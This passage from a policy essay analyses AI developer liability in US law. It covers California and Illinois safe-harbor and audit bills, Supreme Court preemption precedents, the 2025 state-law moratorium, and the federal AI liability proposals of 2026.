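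The claim is closer to the truth for open models. A developer's duty of care extended to copies it no longer controlled, including copies whose safeguards someone had removed. Meta could therefore have been liable for an attack carried out with a downloaded model, if a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger and not published the model. But the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer still controlled.

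Read literally, the bill's wording covered a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap modifications that a criminal is most likely to make. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have declined to apply the wording literally.

In 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt and publish protocols for reducing catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). These disclosure duties replaced SB 1047's liability for harm, and legislators dropped a requirement for annual outside audits before passing the law.

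### Three safe harbors

Other legislators offered developers protection from lawsuits if they met certain conditions. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act. California's SB 813 began the same year as a safe harbor for certified AI systems. In February 2026, Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026).

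| | RISE Act | SB 813, as of March 2025 | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection? | Developers, including firms that sell a system under their own brand | Anyone sued over a certified model or application | Companies that have trained a frontier model |
| From which claims? | Errors when a licensed professional uses AI to serve a client | Personal injury and property damage | Certain disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
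| On what conditions? | Public documents about the model and its instructions, plus warnings to professionals | Certification at the time of the injury | A published safety protocol, which the developer followed before release, and a published report |
| Who checks in advance? | Nobody | A private body that the attorney general has approved | Nobody, unless the developer chooses a route that involves government evaluation |
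| What forfeits protection? | Recklessness, willful misconduct, or a late update that causes harm | Intentional misconduct, or loss of the certificate before the injury | Causing the disaster intentionally or recklessly |

Senator Lummis wanted the **RISE Act** to protect developers whose tools are used by trained people. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, her office argues that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when a licensed professional uses their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment.

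The RISE Act's immunity would cover negligence, because the bill's definition of an error includes false output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". If a diagnostic system missed a tumor because its developer had tested it carelessly, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. If the doctor had behaved reasonably, that claim would fail and the patient would collect nothing.

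In return, the developer would have to publish documents that include the hidden instructions a model receives before it answers a user and the guidance given to the people who rate its answers during training. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure.

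These documents could prevent some injuries. A doctor who knows that a system often misses small tumors can order another scan, much as pilots took more care once they could no longer sue the makers of old planes. But a doctor can't repeat the developer's tests or retrain the model.

The first version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI systems. Each organization would have had to show how it would check that developers took "heightened care". Certification would have been a complete defense unless the misconduct was intentional, so a victim who proved negligence would still have lost. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organization that hoped to become a certifier.

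The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also worried that companies would avoid looking for problems so that nobody could show they had caused harm on purpose, and that certifiers would lower their standards to win customers. Consumer lawyers and the California Chamber of Commerce both opposed the bill, though the Chamber mainly objected to vague terms and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. A group of academics and other AI experts replied that government agencies could not keep up with fast-moving technology.

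In April 2025 the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the shield. A court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but a victim could overcome the presumption with evidence. The law that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity and no presumption. It says only that an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The consumer lawyers had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider compliance with such standards, so the final law gives developers little they didn't already have. It also doesn't require them to undergo an audit.

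### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444 applied to any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or with computing costs above $100 million. Its shield covered only harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result from the model either causing or materially enabling the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield would not have covered the suits over teenagers' suicides or a large cyberattack that human hackers directed with a model's help.

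The threshold would have given developers a reason to avoid some precautions. Suppose a careless developer's system is about to do $2 billion of damage, and a precaution would limit the damage to $900 million. The developer would owe nothing if it skipped the precaution, because the shield would apply, but could owe the whole $900 million if it took the precaution, because the damage would fall below the threshold.

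A developer lost the shield if it had caused the disaster "intentionally or recklessly". Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it, whereas negligence includes failing to notice risks that a reasonable company would have noticed. A developer that never looked for a danger would therefore have had a better defense than one that found it and went ahead. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bar was very low, because strict liability for highly dangerous activities normally applies regardless of the defendant's state of mind. AI developers are more likely to face claims for negligence than for strict liability, but negligence is also much easier for victims to prove than recklessness.

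The developer also had to publish a safety protocol with a high-level summary of its tests, danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and plans for monitoring the model. When the model came out, the developer had to publish a report summarizing the test results and what it had done about any risks it found. It could redact both documents to protect trade secrets.

The bill required a developer to follow its safety protocol before releasing a model, and a court could check whether it had if the developer claimed the shield. Munis's report that the bill had no way to enforce the protocol is therefore slightly too harsh. But the bill set no minimum for what a developer had to commit to in the protocol. For example, a developer had to state "whether and how" it would use outside experts, so it could comply by saying it would use none. The wording also did not clearly require the developer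 to keep following the protocol after release, when monitoring matters most.

Developers could also qualify in easier ways. A developer with a similar protocol could accept the European Union's safety requirements for AI models or let a federal agency evaluate its models, even if the agency didn't conclude that they were safe. Complying with another state's similar rules also counted, and SB 53 already required large developers to publish their protocols. Those developers might therefore have had to do almost nothing more to get the shield.

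OpenAI told Wired that it supported the bill's approach, which it said would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. It also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* calls this support a notable shift for a company that had mostly resisted restrictive bills. OpenAI's reasons support publishing safety plans, but they don't explain why a company that publishes one should escape liability for negligence.

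Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was an exaggeration, because the shield did not cover smaller harms or reckless conduct. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which required published safety and child protection plans and made developers liable if their models seriously harmed a child. Weil told Munis that OpenAI's bill was "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

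The bill's shield began at $1 billion, which the largest developers could pay. This weakens one possible defense of the bill, that the shield changes little because no developer could pay for the worst disasters. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### The audit law Illinois passed instead

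Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. In OpenAI's statement *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed the California, New York and Illinois legislation as progress toward a common national baseline. Within a few months, OpenAI had moved from backing a liability shield to backing a law without one, though supporting SB 315 did not commit it to opposing shields elsewhere.

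The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it from 2028. An independent auditor must check their compliance every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on its findings. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

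The law gives victims no new right to sue over a violation, but it preserves every right and remedy they already have. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those sums are small for a company of this size, and well below the $15 million cost of the precaution in the invented example. Most of the financial pressure to take costly precautions still has to come from tort law.

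NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the audits test whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer that sets itself weak standards can therefore pass easily. This weakness is tolerable under SB 315 because a developer that passes its audit can still lose a negligence case.

### Requiring the precaution or only a document

The same weakness would have been much more serious under SB 3444, because a modest protocol could earn the full shield. A developer that promised an expensive precaution would have to carry it out before release or risk losing its protection, while one that promised only a few cheap tests would face no such risk. This gave companies a reason to write less ambitious safety plans and made the bill similar to the safe harbor for paperwork in the invented example.

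The first version of SB 813 came closer to requiring the precaution itself, since a certifier had to judge whether the developer had taken heightened care. But the certifiers would compete for developers' business. The RISE Act required documents instead, though professionals could at least use them to avoid some errors.

A legislature could avoid these problems by writing the necessary precautions into the law, if it knew what they were. Anthropic argued against early enforcement of SB 1047 on the grounds that nobody knew this yet. If that is right, legislators also can't easily decide in advance which precautions should excuse a developer from liability. A court hearing a case after an accident can treat a protocol or an audit as evidence of care, as SB 1047 proposed and SB 813 now provides, and still ask whether the developer should have done more.

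## Federal preemption as a shield

A court can ask that question only if state law gives the victim a claim, and Congress can override state law. A federal statute can bar injury claims without mentioning lawsuits or damages, and whether it does can depend on one or two words of its text.

### How a statute ends claims it never mentions

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. He sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York's ordinary injury law. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter after a detailed review, and a 1976 federal statute barred states from imposing any safety "requirement" on such a device that differed from or added to the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for the company, 8 to 1. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a jury that finds a catheter unsafe in effect demands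 a different design, so a duty of care is also a requirement. The statute gave patients no federal claim as a replacement, but they can still sue under state law if a manufacturer breaks the federal rules.

In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), by contrast, the Supreme Court allowed a state injury claim to proceed. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. Her husband claimed that the engine should have had a propeller guard. The federal boating statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set a different safety standard. A unanimous Court held that these words meant statutes and agency rules, not the duties that judges enforce in injury cases. If "law" were broad enough to include those duties, it would also have included regulations, and Congress would have had no reason to add "regulation". The statute also had a savings clause, under which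 a manufacturer that met the federal standards could still be liable for injuries.

Slightly broader wording in a statute can lead to the opposite result. The airline deregulation statute overrides any state "law, regulation, or other provision having the force and effect of law" on prices, routes and services, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that this includes judge-made claims.

Federal law can also defeat a state-law claim even when no clause expressly overrides it. Under conflict preemption, state law gives way if a company can't obey both state and federal law, or if the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that her 1987 Accord should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint so that airbags would arrive gradually, and a 5 to 4 majority held that her claim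 would obstruct that plan. The car safety statute had a savings clause much like the one for boats, but the Court held that the clause didn't block conflict preemption.

The argument often fails, however. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld an award to a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of a nausea drug. Federal approval of the drug's label did not protect the manufacturer, because the company could have strengthened the warning on its own.

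A federal rule that only required AI developers to publish safety plans would probably not preempt negligence claims, because a developer can publish a plan and also take more care than it promised. A federal license to release a model would be a greater threat to victims' claims, because the developer could argue, as Medtronic did, that the government had already judged the product safe enough.

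### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation" that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill made exceptions for laws that helped companies deploy AI, for criminal penalties, and for general laws that treated AI the same way as comparable technology. It set no federal safety rules for developers in return.

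Ordinary injury claims would probably have survived, because the wording is close to that in *Sprietsma* and negligence is a general law that isn't specific to AI. But the text listed "civil liability" among the burdens that a state could place on AI only through a general law, so states could not have enforced a statute that made AI developers strictly liable, or a version of SB 1047. If judges had decided that advanced AI was abnormally dangerous and called for strict liability, developers could have argued that the judges were no longer treating it like comparable technology.

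A budget bill can pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes only if its provisions concern federal money. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving broadband grants. A state that wanted part of a new $500 million fund would have had to pause enforcement of its AI laws. Opponents warned that the wording also put money from an existing $42 billion program at risk.

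In late June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years. Their version exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, but only if those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition would have given developers a new defense against the laws the exemption was meant to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. The vote was more lopsided than the actual opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to strike the moratorium once the deal had collapsed.

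### The case for a single federal rule

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build a different one for each state. The strictest large state can therefore set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and supporters fear that conflicting duties will slow American companies while Chinese competitors catch up.

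The point about national effects is sound. It is a good reason for federal rules on how companies train and test models, but a weaker reason to remove injury claims. Carmakers and drug companies also sell nationally, and they have long operated under 50 versions of tort law. The argument about China depends on what the state rules cost. The paperwork and audits under California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 cost little compared with training a frontier model. Open-ended liability could cost much more, but only for a developer whose systems do a lot of harm.

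Opponents of the moratorium objected mainly that Congress offered nothing to replace the state laws the moratorium would displace. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, raises the same objection to the 2025 plan, although he favors a federal framework for the most advanced models. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that states have protected families from technology companies while Congress stalled. Removing a state duty without adding a federal one creates the moral hazard that critics see in any liability shield.

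### What a president can do alone

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Other agencies were to look for ways to override state rules, and White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress.

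The order couldn't displace a state law by itself. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but not presidential orders. An agency can override state law by issuing a rule, but only within powers that Congress has given it. The task force had to persuade judges that a state law broke the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law. The Supreme Court had weakened the argument from interstate commerce in 2023, when it upheld California's restrictions on pork from pigs kept in cramped spaces even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

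The order singled out a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado then replaced it with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. The federal government got much of what it wanted without a ruling that would bind other states. A complete victory in court would not have affected injury claims, because only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the 2024 law.

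### The 2026 proposals

The federal plans of 2026 differ in how much state law they would override and in what they would ask of developers in return.

| Proposal | State law it would override | Duty it would add | Effect on ordinary injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Rules on AI development, and penalties for a third party's misuse of a model | No general safety duty for developers | Most survive, but claims over misuse are at risk |
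| Blackburn draft, March | Mainly state rules on catastrophic risks | A duty of care and federal product liability | Survive, alongside new federal claims |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits | Most survive |
| Senate talks, September | State AI laws, in wording not yet public | A duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Unknown |
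| Anthropic draft, October | Some state rules on frontier models | Outside evaluation, and court orders that could halt a model | Unclear |

The White House framework comes closest to a pure shield. It recommends that states keep their general laws against fraud and their protections for children, but that Congress bar states from penalizing developers when someone else uses a model to break the law. "Penalize" might mean only fines. If courts read it to include damages, as they read "requirement" in *Riegel*, the families of people killed with a weapon designed with a model's help might have no claim against the model's developer.

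Blackburn released her draft the same month, and Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) discusses both plans. Her draft would widen liability in several ways, including by repealing Section 230 after two years. She presented it as a single national rulebook, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* warns companies that the draft's savings clause may leave many general state laws in force, including consumer protection laws.

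### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed plan in June. Under the 269-page draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Federally licensed auditors would check each company twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

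At that rate, after 15 days the penalty would exceed the $15 million cost of the precaution in the invented example. But the draft doesn't clearly require the precaution. Bullock points out that a company could hire an auditor, open its records and then perhaps ignore the auditor's criticism. He still prefers the federal audits to the Illinois ones, because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards and license the auditors. He argues that auditors in Illinois will compete to be easy on their clients, and that only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit will discourage companies from hiring the most lenient.

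The override covers laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not general laws or laws about what happens after deployment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls this far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but expects problems where a state law covers both development and use. A chatbot law might survive if it governs how a company offers the product, but might be preempted if a company can comply only by retraining the model.

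Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk, but federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. The Court struck down the sales ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses. By that reasoning, the draft would reach well beyond the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly override Colorado's SB 189 and parts of a Texas law against building AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. He would accept a version that replaced state frontier safety laws with the federal audits and overrode no other state laws. He worries more about laws that states haven't written yet, because the draft would block new ones until 2029 while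 the technology changes quickly.

Negligence claims would mostly survive as general law. But the draft would protect victims better with a sentence, like the one in the boating statute, stating that compliance doesn't excuse a company from liability. Without it, a developer whose federally licensed auditor had approved its safeguards could try a version of Honda's argument in *Geier*. That argument would be fairly hard to win, because an audit that sets a minimum doesn't stop a developer from doing more.

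The draft pleased few people in either camp. Carson told Roll Call that it would turn a federal minimum for state laws into a maximum, while the industry group NetChoice supported the effort but disliked the audits. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the audit and transparency provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. CFO Dive reported that the bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk".

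### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could also block a release, subject to challenge in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The value of a federal duty of care to victims depends on who can enforce it. If only the government could sue, and the override reached state injury claims, victims would have less legal recourse than they have now. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29, with no committee action possible before the election.

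On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It covered developers above 10^25 training operations and $500 million in revenue, and would have let courts halt a model for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The government would have had to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a judge, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Department could act on its own finding. Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker. The company conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). As *Riegel* and *Sprietsma* show, imprecise wording can decide whether victims keep their claims.

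### Proposals to widen liability

The administration itself was praising liability by September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety was best guaranteed if creators were "liable for what they build and generate", according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Since most existing injury law is state law, their position is compatible with federal preemption only if a savings clause preserves those state laws.

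Existing law also has gaps. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that courts have few precedents for dividing blame between a model's developer and the business that deploys it.

Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create federal claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A business that only deployed a system could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. This would direct claims at the company with the most control over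 the design, but keep the deployer in the case if the developer couldn't pay. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections.

Trahan went further on October 7, 2026, with a discussion draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. It would hold developers responsible for harm done by their AI agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Semafor's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) describes the draft as an attempt to clarify who is liable. The draft would help victims who might be unable to prove negligence, like those in Weil's example of the agent that steals identities. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy is closer to a negligence standard. It would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack.

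These bills would let more claims through, but they wouldn't make a judgment-proof developer able to pay.

### What a savings clause would keep

The wording of a federal preemption law could determine whether suits like those the state attorneys general have brought against OpenAI can proceed. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the eight accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

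The allegation about misleading the public is the safest from preemption. States have general laws against deceiving consumers, and a savings clause for general laws would preserve a claim under them. The Great American AI Act draft would also protect the claim on a second ground, because advertising a chatbot happens after deployment. Under the five-year compromise of 2025, however, OpenAI could have argued that even a general law put a disproportionate burden on AI.

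Claims that ChatGPT's design was dangerous would be somewhat less secure against preemption. Negligence and product liability are general laws, but a plaintiff may have to show that OpenAI should have trained or tested the model differently. OpenAI could then argue that the state was regulating development through a jury. The exception for general laws should usually defeat that argument. A claim under a state statute written for chatbots could not rely on that exception, so the statute would have to qualify as regulating use.

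The remedy a state seeks could matter as much to preemption as the claim it brings. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such an order would directly control how the company trains its models, whereas damages for past deception would give it little direction on training. Of everything the states have sought, this order is the most likely to conflict with a federal ban on state regulation of AI development.

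### After the midterms

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills had left House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators also blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). This makes a broad override of state laws with nothing in return much less likely. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party shouldn't wait for the 2028 presidential election to act. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a federal law will probably have to trade some preemption for some duties,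 as the Great American AI Act draft did.

Cruz had said his committee could take up a Senate bill only in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Bills that don't pass by then, including the AI LEAD Act and the FRONTIER Act, lapse in January. Durbin is also retiring. Until Congress acts, state law continues to govern most injury claims against developers.
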